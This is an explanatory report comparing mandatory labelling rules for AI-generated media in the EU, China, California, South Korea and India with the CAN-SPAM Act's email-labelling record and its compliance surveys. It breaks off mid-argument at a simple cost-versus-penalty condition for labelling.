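# Mandatory labels for AI-generated media and the precedent of CAN-SPAM

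## What CAN-SPAM and the AI-labelling laws require

Mandatory labels for AI-generated media are notices or hidden signals that the law requires on images, audio, video or text that AI has produced or altered. China has required them since September 2025 and the European Union since August 2026. California, South Korea and India have their own rules. The purpose is much the same in each place. Someone who sees a realistic video of a politician should be able to find out that AI made it, and a social network's software should be able to detect this when it sorts uploads.

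The CAN-SPAM Act, which the US Congress passed in 2003, required commercial email to be identified as advertising, but early surveys found that fewer than one percent of sampled spam messages met the law's requirements. That is an uncomfortable precedent for AI-labelling laws, though how far it applies depends partly on how similar the rules are. As written, CAN-SPAM placed nearly all of its burden on whoever sent a message or paid for it, while the AI laws place much of theirs on the company that built the tool.

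A *label* is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as a caption reading "AI-generated" or a spoken announcement. A *machine-readable mark* is a signal in or attached to a file that software can read. It may be in the metadata (descriptive data stored with the picture or sound) or, as a *watermark*, in the pixels, sound or word choices. *Provenance* is the record of where content came from and how it was changed. European law divides responsibility between the *provider*, the company that supplies an AI system, and the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses the system to make or publish content. *Unsolicited commercial email* is advertising email the recipient did not ask for, whether or not it is lawful, and *spam* is the everyday word for unsolicited bulk email.

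### CAN-SPAM's duties on senders

Congress passed CAN-SPAM because of the volume of unsolicited commercial email. In the opening findings of the Act, printed in the United States Code as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), legislators estimated that such email made up over half of all email traffic, up from 7 percent in 2001. They thought most of it was fraudulent or deceptive in at least one respect. They also conceded that federal legislation alone could not solve the problem and that technical measures and cooperation with other countries would also be needed.

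The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since 1 January 2004, regulates commercial email rather than banning it. It covers any email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service, including single messages and messages the recipient asked for. Receipts, warranty notices, account statements and similar messages are exempt from most of the duties, but they may not carry false routing information.

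Suppose a shop wants to email a million strangers an offer on watches. It may do so without asking any of them, provided that it meets these conditions:

- The header (the sender's address and the routing data) must be neither false nor misleading. Hijacking someone else's computer to disguise the origin counts as misleading.
- The subject line must not mislead a reasonable recipient about what is inside.
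- The message must contain a working return address or web mechanism for opting out, and that mechanism must keep working for at least 30 days. Once a recipient uses it, the shop has ten business days to stop.
- The message must give a valid physical postal address and a clear notice of the right to opt out.
- It must carry "clear and conspicuous identification that the message is an advertisement or solicitation".

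The last of these is the nearest thing in the Act to an AI label, but Congress prescribed neither its wording nor its position. It also barred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the Act, from requiring "any specific words, characters, marks, or labels" for this purpose or making senders put the notice in the subject line. One sender can write "This is an advertisement" at the top of the message and another can put a differently worded sentence lower down, and both may comply if the notice is clear and conspicuous. People can still understand these notices, but a mail filter has no fixed phrase to search for. The duty to include the notice also lapses if the recipient has given prior consent, although the postal address and the opt-out stay compulsory.

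CAN-SPAM covers both the firm that sends a message and the firm that pays for it to be sent, because "initiating" a message includes procuring one. A separate provision covers a business that profits when somebody promotes its goods through email with false headers, if the business knows or should know about the promotion and takes no reasonable step to prevent or report it. Companies that merely carry the mail have no labelling duty, and the Act leaves them free to refuse mail under their own policies.

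The FTC, certain sector regulators, state attorneys general and internet access providers harmed by the mail can enforce CAN-SPAM. Ordinary recipients cannot sue under it. The FTC can seek a civil penalty for each unlawful email, which rises with inflation and was $53,088 in 2025. For a missing advertising notice, states can claim up to $250 per message and internet access providers up to $25, but only if the sender has engaged in a "pattern or practice" of such omissions. A state seeking damages must generally also show that the sender knew or should have known about the omission. The law caps these damages at $2 million for states and $1 million for internet access providers, and courts may triple either sum for wilful breaches. At $250 a message, a sender reaches the state cap after 8,000 emails, and further emails add nothing to the state's claim. No cap applies to false headers, which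 suggests that Congress considered them a more serious offence than missing notices.

### The one fixed label, and the one Congress put off

For pornography, Congress did the opposite of what it did for advertising in general and ordered the FTC to prescribe a mark within 120 days. The mark's stated purposes were to inform the recipient and "to facilitate filtering", so both people and software had to be able to recognize it.

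The agency chose the phrase "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Implementing the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2005), the phrase must be in capital letters and take up the first nineteen characters of the subject line, counting the space after the colon. The rest of the subject line may contain nothing sexually oriented. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) advised that when a mail program puts "fwd:" in front of the phrase, the person forwarding the message has to delete "fwd:" to comply.

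The rule also limits what recipients first see when they open the message to the mark, the notice that the message is an advertisement, the opt-out, the postal address and instructions for reaching the explicit material. The FTC (2004) called this the electronic equivalent of a "brown paper wrapper". Recipients see no pictures unless they take a further step. The FTC published the rule on 19 April 2004 and it took effect on 19 May, according to the record of *Label for Email Messages Containing Sexually Oriented Material* (2004). Messages to people who have already consented are exempt. Otherwise, anyone who knowingly omits the mark or the wrapper faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both, by far the harshest penalty for a labelling violation in the Act.

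Congress could have required a fixed, filterable label on ordinary advertising nationwide. Several states already required "ADV" at the start of the subject line of unsolicited advertisements. Instead, Congress told the FTC to report within 18 months, either with a plan for making commercial email identifiable from its subject line, by "ADV" or a comparable identifier, or with its reasons for recommending against one. The FTC recommended against it in 2005. The Act also overrode state laws that expressly regulated commercial email, except those aimed at falsity or deception, and that exception does not cover a simple requirement to write "ADV". Legislators had complained that the states' standards differed and that honest businesses could not tell which law applied, since an email address does not reveal where its owner lives.

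The United States has never had a national "ADV" label. Anyone who cites CAN-SPAM as a failed label has to specify whether they mean the free-form advertising notice, which software could not easily look for, or the "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" label, which it could.

### The European Union: one duty for the toolmaker, another for the publisher

The EU's AI Act requires separate disclosures for software and for people, whereas the "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" label on email served both. According to the European Commission's official text of *Article 50*, providers must add a mark that software can detect, and deployers must add a label for people.

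Providers of any system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must ensure that its outputs carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible, with allowance for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. This standard is softer than requiring nineteen characters in a subject line, which an inspector can check at a glance, because engineers can disagree in good faith about whether a watermark is robust enough. The duty applies wherever the provider is based, if people use the system's output in the EU. It also applies to open-source generative systems, which the Act's open-source exclusion does not cover, according to *Deciphering the EU AI Act* by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

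Deployers must label two kinds of AI output. One is the deepfake, which the Act defines as image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The other is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, public health and consumer safety. The label must reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. The European Commission explains in its question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* that people must be able to perceive the label without any special tool. A deployer therefore cannot rely only on the hidden mark that the provider embedded.

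The exemptions take out a lot of material:

- Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. The Commission also excludes source code, short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, and output that passes from machine to machine without any person seeing it.
- Deployers need not label public-interest text that a person has reviewed, or that has been under editorial control, if somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check does not count as review.
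- Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only disclose that they contain deepfakes, in a way that does not spoil the work.
- Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt from both duties.

The definition of a deployer further limits the labelling duty by excluding personal, non-professional use. In the European Commission's example, the Act does not apply to a private individual who makes a deepfake and spreads it on social media. An advertising agency that made the same video would have to label it, and so would an individual who regularly earned money from such videos. The provider of the system used to make the private individual's deepfake still had to mark its output, and this hidden mark is the only one that Article 50 requires for the file. The article does not require the social network to look for the mark or show it to anybody.

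Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave some providers more time to adapt "without disrupting the market". Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. Deployers and providers of newer systems got no extension. Since 2 December, the marking duty has covered both old and new generative systems. Content generated before 2 August does not have to be labelled retroactively, though the Commission encourages it.

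A breach of either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

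### China: the platform has to check

China's rules apply further down the chain. Their basic design dates from regulations on "deep synthesis" (the official term for AI-generated and AI-altered media) that took effect on 10 January 2023. According to ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, those regulations introduced the two levels that later rules build on: "implicit" marks, which users do not perceive, and "explicit" marks, which the law requires where the public might otherwise be confused. In this report, implicit marks are called machine-readable marks and explicit marks are called labels.

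The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turned that design into specific instructions. The internet regulator issued them jointly with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting authority. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as a companion national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025).

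Under the Measures, AI-generated text needs a written notice or symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or a prominent notice in the surrounding interface. Audio needs a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal. Video needs a notice on its opening frame and another near the player. The service that generated the content must also record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic, along with its own name or code and a content number.

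Platforms that distribute content must then check the metadata for the mark. If it is there, the platform tells viewers that the item is AI-generated. If the mark is missing but the uploader declares the item synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration but the platform finds traces of generation, it labels the item as suspected AI-generated content. In all three cases the platform adds its own entry to the metadata. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and, if so, check their labelling materials.

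China's rules also impose duties on ordinary users, which Europe's do not. In the text circulated by Zhejiang A&F University, Article 10 requires anyone who publishes synthetic content through an online service to declare it and to use the labelling function supplied. It also forbids anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the labels and marks, or to supply others with tools for doing so. CAN-SPAM had no equivalent ban for its advertising notice and had little need for one, because the person likely to remove the notice was the sender, who was already required to include it.

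Article 9 makes a large exception by letting a service provide output without the visible label when a user asks for it. The service's user agreement must first make the user responsible for labelling, and the service must keep, for at least six months, a log of who received the material. The metadata mark is still required. The Measures set no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the relevant authorities under other laws and regulations, so the penalty for a missing label depends on which of those an authority applies.

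### California, South Korea and India

The United States has no federal AI-labelling law in force, only proposals such as the AI Labeling Act bill of 2026. California enacted its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, in 2024. It applies to companies whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, and it covers images, video and audio but not text. Each generated file must contain a "latent disclosure", a machine-readable mark that conveys the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company must also offer users the option of adding a visible label, and it must supply a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made a given file. When it licenses the system to others, it must require them by contract to keep the marking capability, and it must revoke the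 licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

These duties were due to start on 1 January 2026, but Assembly Bill 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. The bill also added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect standard provenance data in the files they carry, let users inspect it and not knowingly strip it out. From the same day, sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that do not place the required disclosures. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must give users of new models the option of embedding provenance data in what they capture. This last duty covers genuine recordings, as does part of the platforms' duty,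 because provenance data may show that a camera captured the content or that an AI system made or altered it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to notify users, label the output and put a clear notice on realistic fakes. Violators face fines of up to 30 million won, but the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year. India's amended Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that let people create synthetic audio or visual material to label it prominently and embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must also obtain and check uploaders' declarations, or risk losing their legal immunity for what users post.

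### The rules side by side

The table below shows who must mark content under each law, which is the important difference for the comparison with email. A CAN-SPAM notice appeared only if the sender chose to write it, and fraudulent senders had a strong reason not to. The EU's deepfake label similarly depends on each deployer choosing to add it. The machine-readable marks in Europe, China and California depend on far fewer companies. These companies have offices, revenue and something to lose from a fine, and they can apply the mark by default before the user touches the file. If the email record can directly predict anything, it is how well labels that publishers must add will work.

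| Rule | Who must mark | What the mark is | Who reads it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM, advertising notice (1 January 2004) | Sender of commercial email | Any clear notice that the message is an advertisement | Recipient | Civil penalty per email ($53,088 in 2025); state damages of $2 million, or $6 million if wilful |
| CAN-SPAM, adult label (19 May 2004) | Sender of sexually oriented commercial email | "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line, plus a covering first screen | Recipient and mail filter | Five years in prison and a fine |
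| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) (2 August 2026; older systems 2 December 2026) | Provider | Machine-readable mark | Software | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) (2 August 2026) | Deployer, professional use only | Visible or audible label on deepfakes and some public-interest text | People | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's Measures (1 September 2025) | Generating service, distributing platform and user | Label plus metadata mark | People, platforms and other software | No figure in the Measures; other laws apply |
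| California AI Transparency Act (2 August 2026) | Provider with over a million monthly users | Machine-readable mark; visible label at the user's option | Software, and people if the user opts in | $5,000 per violation per day |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (22 January 2026) | Business offering generative AI | Notice to users and label on output | Mainly people | 30 million won |
| India's amended IT Rules (20 February 2026) | Service offering generation tools; large social media platform | Prominent label plus permanent metadata | People and software | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

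## How many senders complied with CAN-SPAM

Nobody has measured what share of all commercial senders obeyed CAN-SPAM. The well-known figure of less than one percent is the share of messages that complied. Two companies that sold spam filters produced it in early January 2004, when the law was days old. One of them kept counting and found an average of 3 percent for the year. When the FTC tested 100 of the biggest online merchants a year later, however, 89 percent honoured every request to stop sending mail. These results are compatible because a few prolific spammers can send more messages than a thousand law-abiding shops.

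### Where "fewer than one percent" comes from

Commtouch, an email-security company, announced on 8 January 2004 that fewer than 1 percent of the bulk messages it had analysed met CAN-SPAM's requirements (eWeek, *CAN-SPAM Misses Mark*, 2004). Sturdevant (2004) was more exact in *Anti-Spam Law Has Yet to Stem the Tide*, reporting that one in 1,000 of the messages Commtouch had marked as spam contained both a valid unsubscribe address and a postal address.

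MX Logic, a Denver firm that filtered email for about 900 corporate customers, got a similar result. In a random sample of just over 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails from the first week of January, it found three that complied, The Register reported. Scott Chasin, the firm's chief technology officer, said the non-compliant messages "appeared to be from all types of companies", and thought businesses were assuming an unofficial grace period. That is plausible, because President Bush had signed the Act on 16 December, which gave companies about two weeks, over Christmas, to change their mailings.

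A few days later a third filter vendor, Audiotrieve, found 102 compliant messages in 1,000. Techdirt pointed out that either a lot of spammers had started complying within four days or somebody's sample was flawed. Chance could not produce a gap between three and 102 in samples of that size. The difference in dates doesn't explain much of the gap either, because MX Logic later examined 10,000 messages a week for the four weeks ending 6 February, and Route Fifty's *Spammers continue to ignore Can-Spam law* (2004) reported that less than 3 percent complied.

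MX Logic continued these weekly samples for years. The share of messages that complied held at about 3 percent through April 2004, fell to 1 percent in May and June, and reached the year's low of 0.54 percent in July, according to a news story that LinuxSecurity reposted. It then rose to 4 percent in October, 6 percent in November and 7 percent in December. Over the whole year, 97 percent of the sampled messages failed to comply, according to Government Technology's *States, Companies Begin to Can Spam*. In 2005 the compliant share ranged between 2 and 5 percent, according to the business magazine CFO. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported that it never reached 1 percent in 2006. "Fewer than one percent" is therefore right for the first week of the law, for July 2004 and for 2006, but too low for the first year as a whole.

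Commtouch's later figures were higher. Internet News' *The Deadly Duo* (2004) reported 3 percent for March and 5 percent for April, and Globes' *Commtouch* gave 9.8 percent for June. Another company in the same business published a rate of 1 percent for June. Commtouch applied strict tests that month, requiring a working return address, a postal address, an unsubscribe option, an honest subject line and a clear notice that the message was an advertisement. Stricter tests would have lowered its rate, so the difference more likely comes from which messages each firm caught or how leniently it judged them.

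Both firms had a commercial interest in reporting low compliance, because companies that sell filters benefit when customers believe the law will not stop spam. Chasin told reporters that legislation needed anti-spam technology alongside it. Still, Commtouch published a compliance rate that rose roughly tenfold in six months, even though the increase did not help its sales pitch. A researcher with no filter to sell also found low compliance.

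### Several requirements at once

Each of these rates is the share of messages that passed every test in a set. A message with an accurate subject line and a working opt-out but no postal address counts as a failure, just as one with forged headers does. The choice of tests greatly affects the rate. In spring 2004, MX Logic found that 12 percent of spam met every requirement except that the subject line match the contents, while its overall compliance rate was about 3 percent.

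MX Logic's tests also seem to have changed. In January and February 2004, the firm looked for an opt-out and a postal address. *Can Spam Compliance Down In August* (Davis, 2005) reports that by August 2005 the firm was assessing the subject line, the means of unsubscribing and the tag on pornographic messages. Small changes in the reported compliance rate may therefore reflect the different tests rather than changes in what senders did.

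The most transparent count comes from a university researcher's study published in 2007. The researcher randomly selected 1,133 advertisements from about 4,800 messages that five email accounts received in June 2004, and 801 from more than 1,900 that two of those accounts received in September and October 2006. The researcher excluded obvious scams, such as fake bank notices, because they were not trying to sell anything, along with messages in other languages, blank messages and same-day duplicates. The researcher then checked, as an ordinary user could, whether each advertisement's subject line made clear what was for sale, whether the message gave the advertiser's physical address, and whether the opt-out worked when tried.

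| Test | June 2004 (1,133 messages) | September–October 2006 (801 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line reveals the product | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| Physical address | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| Working opt-out | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| All three | 14.3% (162 messages) | 5.7% (46 messages) |

The rates in the last row are higher than they would be if meeting one requirement were unrelated to meeting the others. In that case, multiplying the three separate rates would give 5.4 percent for 2004 and 0.6 percent for 2006. The actual rate was nearly three times as high in 2004 and about ten times as high in 2006. In 2006, more than half of the messages that gave a physical address also met all the other requirements. This suggests that a small group of senders was trying to obey the law in full while most of the rest ignored it. Compliance also varied with the type of goods, and only one of the 179 advertisements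 for online pharmacies in the 2004 sample met every requirement.

The fall from 14.3 to 5.7 percent is somewhat uncertain because the second sample came from fewer mailboxes. Many senders also seem to have stopped pretending to comply. A quarter of the advertisements had a nonworking opt-out in 2004. Hardly any had one in 2006, when 87 percent offered no opt-out at all.

The trade publication MarketingSherpa ran a similar experiment in the same period and found less compliance. For *CAN-SPAM Study Results* (2004), its staff planted addresses on the web where spammers' software would collect them, then opened every message sent to one address from February to June and tried to unsubscribe. Only one of the 1,071 messages complied, and it came from a web consultant who stopped writing after the first request. The two studies agree closely on the requirements that anyone can check at a glance.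 In MarketingSherpa's sample, 65.6 percent of messages had no postal address and 41 percent had no opt-out, compared with 66.2 percent and 39 percent in the researcher's.

MarketingSherpa found bogus subject lines on five of 1,071 messages, whereas the university researcher failed the subject lines of more than half of the sample. The researcher applied a stricter standard than the Act, which does not require a subject line to name the product. The subject line "out?" on a pharmacy advertisement is uninformative, but whether it is also misleading is a matter of opinion. Such judgements may account for much of the variation in published compliance rates.

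### The labels on their own

None of these surveys published a separate rate for the notice that a message is an advertisement. Commtouch included the notice among its five tests in June 2004 but reported only the combined result. The published descriptions of the tests by MX Logic and the university researcher don't mention it. The surveys' figures of less than one percent therefore don't measure how much spam carried the advertising label.

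Two other labels were counted separately, one of them the "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" tag. The university researcher found it on nine of 44 explicit messages (20 percent) in June 2004 and on one of nine in 2006. MX Logic reported that one in six complied in June 2004. Two samples with different origins therefore put the labelling rate between 15 and 21 percent in the tag's first full month, far above the full-compliance rate MX Logic was reporting. The 2006 sample is too small to support a trend, since one more labelled message would have doubled the rate.

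The other label was the "ADV" required by earlier state laws. The FTC's *False Claims in Spam* (2003) examined about 1,000 messages and found the label on 2 percent. Roughly 450 came from mail the public had forwarded to the agency in the second half of 2002, another 450 from undercover accounts whose addresses staff had posted online, and 100 from employees' inboxes in March 2003.

That 2 percent may understate compliance, because messages to people in states without such a law did not need the label. But even if only a quarter of the sampled messages went to people in states that required "ADV", and every labelled message was among them, only 8 percent of the messages that needed the label would have had it.

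### Counting companies instead

The results differ when researchers start with a list of companies and sign up for their mail. FTC staff did this with 100 top online merchants, using three new email accounts for each. They opted in to promotions, watched the accounts for six weeks and then asked the merchants to stop. Every merchant that sent mail had clearly explained the right to opt out and provided a way to do it. The FTC reported in 2005 that 89 percent honoured all three requests and 93 percent honoured at least some. *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the FTC's report to Congress, concluded from this study that legitimate marketers were largely complying.

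The study supports only a narrow claim about compliance, because it tested only the opt-out and covered only large retailers with reputations to protect. It could not have measured labelling, because merchants did not have to include an advertising notice in mail that FTC staff had agreed to receive.

Other counts of known companies found more lapses. EmailLabs, which sold email-marketing services, examined 104 emails from large retailers, publishers and Fortune 500 firms in the first half of January 2004. MediaPost's *CAN-SPAM Causing Marketers CAN-fusion* (2004) reported that 95 percent included a way to unsubscribe and none had a misleading subject line, but only 56 percent gave a postal address. ClickZ's *E-Marketers Not Fully CAN-SPAM Compliant* reported that the research firm JupiterResearch tracked more than fifty leading marketers and found that nearly a quarter kept sending mail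 after an opt-out. Some of those were still within the ten business days the law allows, but 16 percent were not.

Arial Software, another seller of email-marketing tools, ran the broadest survey, signing up with 1,057 companies of all sizes over six months. *CAN-SPAM Violaters are Spammers?* (Holland, 2004) reported that 67 percent of the businesses that sent newsletters broke at least one rule. Half offered no unsubscribe link. Yet Arial judged only three of the 1,057 companies to be spamming. Most of these firms were breaking the law while writing to people who had asked to hear from them, which makes Chasin's remark about "all types of companies" look fairer. Counting senders does not always show high compliance, because the result depends on whether the list stops at the top hundred and on how many rules the researchers check.

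### How 99 percent of senders and 1 percent of messages can both comply

The compliance rate depends on whether it counts senders or messages. Suppose that 1,000 firms each send 1,000 emails that obey every rule, and ten spammers each send 10 million that do not. Then 1,000 of the 1,010 senders comply, or 99 percent, but only 1 million of the 101 million messages do, or just under 1 percent.

More generally, let *s* be the share of senders who comply, and let *k* be the number of messages the average non-complier sends for each one the average complier sends. The compliant share of messages is then *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*). In the example, *s* is 0.99 and *k* is 10,000. MX Logic's 3 percent is consistent with nearly all senders complying, but it is equally consistent with half of them complying and the other half sending about 32 times as much mail each. Calculating *s* from the compliant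 share of messages therefore requires knowing *k*.

The real *k* was certainly large. An MX Logic analyst said in 2004 that a relatively small number of hardcore spammers sent most of the world's spam, and the FTC cited estimates that hijacked home computers sent 60 to 80 percent of it. But nobody counted the spammers, and the figures in the example are invented.

The share of emails that complied is easy to confuse with the share of senders that did. Davis reported MX Logic's result for August 2005 as "just 3 percent of marketers", although the firm had sampled emails. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026) cites the 97 percent failure rate in an argument about regulating AI, and correctly describes it as a share of spam.

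Most of the message counts also failed to sample all commercial mail. MX Logic sampled only messages that its filter had already classed as spam. The more lawful mail a filter correctly lets through, the lower the compliance rate in the mail it catches. In the example, if the filter catches all 100 million illegal messages but lets 900,000 of the million lawful ones through to inboxes, the caught mail contains 100,000 lawful messages among 100.1 million. The measured compliance rate then drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, although no sender has behaved differently.

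Each of the other samples had its own way of including some senders and excluding others. Audiotrieve, for instance, used "honeypot" accounts, which exist only to attract spam, according to *Is the CAN-SPAM Law Working?* (2005), a blog's repost of a January 2004 news story.

| Count | How mail or firms entered the sample | Who was mostly missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX Logic, 2004 | A filter had classed the message as spam | Firms whose mail the filter passed | 3% of messages complied |
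| Audiotrieve, January 2004 | The message reached a honeypot account | Firms that write only to people who signed up | 10% of messages complied |
| MarketingSherpa, February–June 2004 | The message reached an address planted online | Firms that write only to people who signed up | 0.1% of messages complied |
| University researcher, June 2004 | The advertisement reached one of five mailboxes | Outright scammers, whom the researcher excluded | 14% of messages passed three tests |
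| FTC, 2002–2003 | The public or staff supplied it, or it reached a planted address | Senders whose mail nobody minded | 2% of messages carried "ADV" |
| Arial Software, 2004 | The company accepted a sign-up | Spammers who write to strangers | 33% of firms sending newsletters broke no rule |
| FTC, 2005 | The merchant was among 100 top online sellers | Small firms and spammers | 89% of merchants honoured every opt-out |

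Selection also makes the trend over time hard to read. InformationWeek cited an estimate that spam volume doubled in the year to October 2006. If all the extra mail was illegal and lawful mail stayed constant, a 5 percent compliance rate would fall to about 2.6 percent even if no sender changed its behavior. But Dark Reading's *MX Reports Email Security* (2006) puts MX Logic's rate at only 0.5 percent in April 2006. Spam made up 61 percent of the email MX Logic handled that month, down from 70 percent a year earlier, so extra spam probably doesn't explain the low rate. Some senders who had been complying may have stopped, or the filter may have become better at letting their mail through, but MX Logic's figures don't show which happened.

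## The view that only law-abiding producers will label

The argument that CAN-SPAM predicts failure for AI labels starts with the incentives to comply. A shop that sells watches loses little by labeling its email as advertising, and a regulator can find and fine it if it doesn't. But a swindler loses the sale once the recipient understands what the message is, and the regulator probably can't find him. A mandatory label would therefore appear mostly on the least harmful mail.

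The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (June 2005) advised Congress against a national "ADV" label, mainly because only law-abiding senders would use it. According to the FTC's announcement, the commissioners approved the report by four votes to one, and the dissenter argued that a label would still help people sort the mail that honest firms send.

### The FTC's reasons

FTC staff interviewed 30 people from 19 organisations and ordered nine internet providers, which held over 60 percent of the market for consumer email accounts, to hand over data about spam. Of the 47 industry groups that sent written comments, 40 opposed any subject-line label, while more than half of the 57 individuals who wrote in generally supported one. Marketers had an interest in avoiding the label, but several internet providers, which were paying to keep spam out, also thought it would be useless.

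The report uses "spam" only for fraudulent, deceptive or misleading messages, and its main argument depends on separating these from honest advertising. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 unsolicited advertisements, 100 from honest firms that write "ADV" and 900 from swindlers who don't. If the provider sends everything marked "ADV" to the junk folder, the share of fraud among the advertisements in the inbox rises from 90 percent to 100 percent. The FTC expected honest marketers to lose customers who might have wanted their offers. It also expected confusion among recipients, who would hardly ever see a labelled message and would not know whether a missing label meant that a message was safe.

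Filters that didn't depend on the sender's cooperation already worked better. Providers refused connections from addresses known for spam, and scored the words in each message by how often they appeared in mail that customers had reported. Microsoft said in 2004 that it was blocking 95 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail, its free email service. Many providers had ignored the "ADV" label even when state laws required senders to use it. Of the providers the FTC asked, only United Online said definitely that it had used the label for filtering. So few messages carried the label that the other providers had little reason to filter by it.

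The FTC also listed practical problems, which are the weakest part of its case. A mail server can read the subject line only after accepting the message, so filtering by label would save the provider little of the cost of handling spam. Some engineers worried that the subject line was already used for too many purposes. Others pointed out that people who don't read English might not understand an English label, though the FTC assumed that any rule would require the label to be in the language of the message.

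The FTC's point about law enforcement was stronger. Investigators could already tell at a glance that a typical spam message was illegal, because it usually broke several rules. They had trouble finding out who had sent it, and a missing "ADV" label did not help them do that. In a footnote, the FTC observed that the new offence would mainly expose senders who were "generally law-abiding and not difficult to find". It preferred to encourage authentication, a technical check that a message comes from the source it names.

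### What happened where labels were compulsory

Twenty American states had passed laws requiring labels on some or all commercial email. FTC staff contacted the attorney general's office in each and found one successful case, *People v. Willis*, in which a California court imposed a $2 million civil penalty. The complaint alleged breaches of nearly every provision of the state's spam law, so the missing label may have contributed little to the result. Missouri tried twice to enforce its law but could not serve legal papers on the defendants.

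The labelling laws in 20 states led to only one case, but most of them had hardly any time to work. Colorado passed the first in 2000, and 14 of the 20 states passed theirs only in 2003, shortly before CAN-SPAM overrode them. Several attorneys general told the FTC that they had lost their labelling laws before they could file a case. The state record is therefore better evidence of how hard it was to find spammers than of what a long-standing label would have achieved.

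A 2001 South Korean law required unsolicited commercial email to carry the Korean equivalent of "ADV" in the subject line. Many senders included the label but wrote it with irregular characters, similar to "A\*D\*V\*", which a person can read but a filter looking for the exact term will miss. In 2002 the legislature banned such alterations and added a separate label for adult material. Spam did not decrease, so late that year lawmakers also required the "@" symbol in the subject line, raised the fines and introduced criminal penalties. The FTC knew of no study of whether the new symbol worked.

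From 2002, Japan required a label of five characters and a star, meaning "unsolicited email advertisement". The FTC cited government data suggesting that spam did not decrease there either. But spam volume is a poor test, because a label is meant to help people sort mail, not to stop anyone from sending it. The labelling rate would be a better measure, but the FTC gave none for either country. The altered characters in South Korea are more informative, because those senders were trying to look compliant while getting past the filters, which places them between senders who obey the law and those who ignore it.

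Evidence from the United Kingdom counts against the FTC's prediction that legitimate marketers would comply with a labelling rule. Companies there generally needed consent to email consumers, so the duty to identify advertising applied mainly to unsolicited messages to businesses. In 2003 a parliamentary group reported that most unsolicited email sent within the country broke this rule, including email from organisations that otherwise regarded themselves as law-abiding. The FTC quoted this finding as evidence that labels fail.

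### Drafting around the rule

Even a sender with a known address can obey a badly drafted rule without informing anyone. Malamud (2005) gives an example in RFC 4096, *Policy-Mandated Labels Such as "Adv:" in Email Subject Headers Considered Ineffective*, a memo for internet engineers. The government of an imaginary country, Freedonia, orders spammers to put "spam:" in the subject line. A lawyer writes a very long subject and places the label near the end of the 998 characters that the email standard allows. Most mail programs display only the first few dozen characters, so he has complied with the rule, but most recipients don't see the label.

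The regulator responds by requiring the label at the beginning. The neighbouring country objects that its law already reserves that position for a different warning. The regulator then asks for the label as close to the beginning as other governments' rules permit. The lawyer spells it in Hebrew letters, which some recipients' computers cannot display. When the regulator tries to exclude scripts that run from right to left, defenders of linguistic diversity defeat the proposal.

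Labeling rules in different countries did conflict. Malamud calculated that a law firm's subject line might have to begin "ADV: @ (Advertisement) legal advertisement" to satisfy Colorado, South Korea and the Florida Bar together. Labels were also difficult to filter, because a program that looks for "@" has to distinguish the Korean label from an ordinary "@" in the subject, and mailing-list software often inserts its own text.

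These are mostly objections to using the subject line. A tightly written rule can close some of the gaps, as the FTC's rule for pornographic email did. Malamud proposed moving labels to a separate header field called "No-Solicit:", where software could find them and they would not have to share space with other text. Metadata marks on AI-generated files follow the same principle. The memo nevertheless advised that mandatory labels should probably be avoided altogether, citing widespread scepticism among engineers that any label would be effective. Moving the label to a separate field does not give swindlers any more reason to include it.

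### When it pays to label

The argument about incentives can be stated as a condition. Let *L* be the producer's loss from labelling, *p* the chance that an authority penalises the producer for leaving the label out, and *F* the penalty. A producer who cares only about money labels when

*L* < *p* × *F*.

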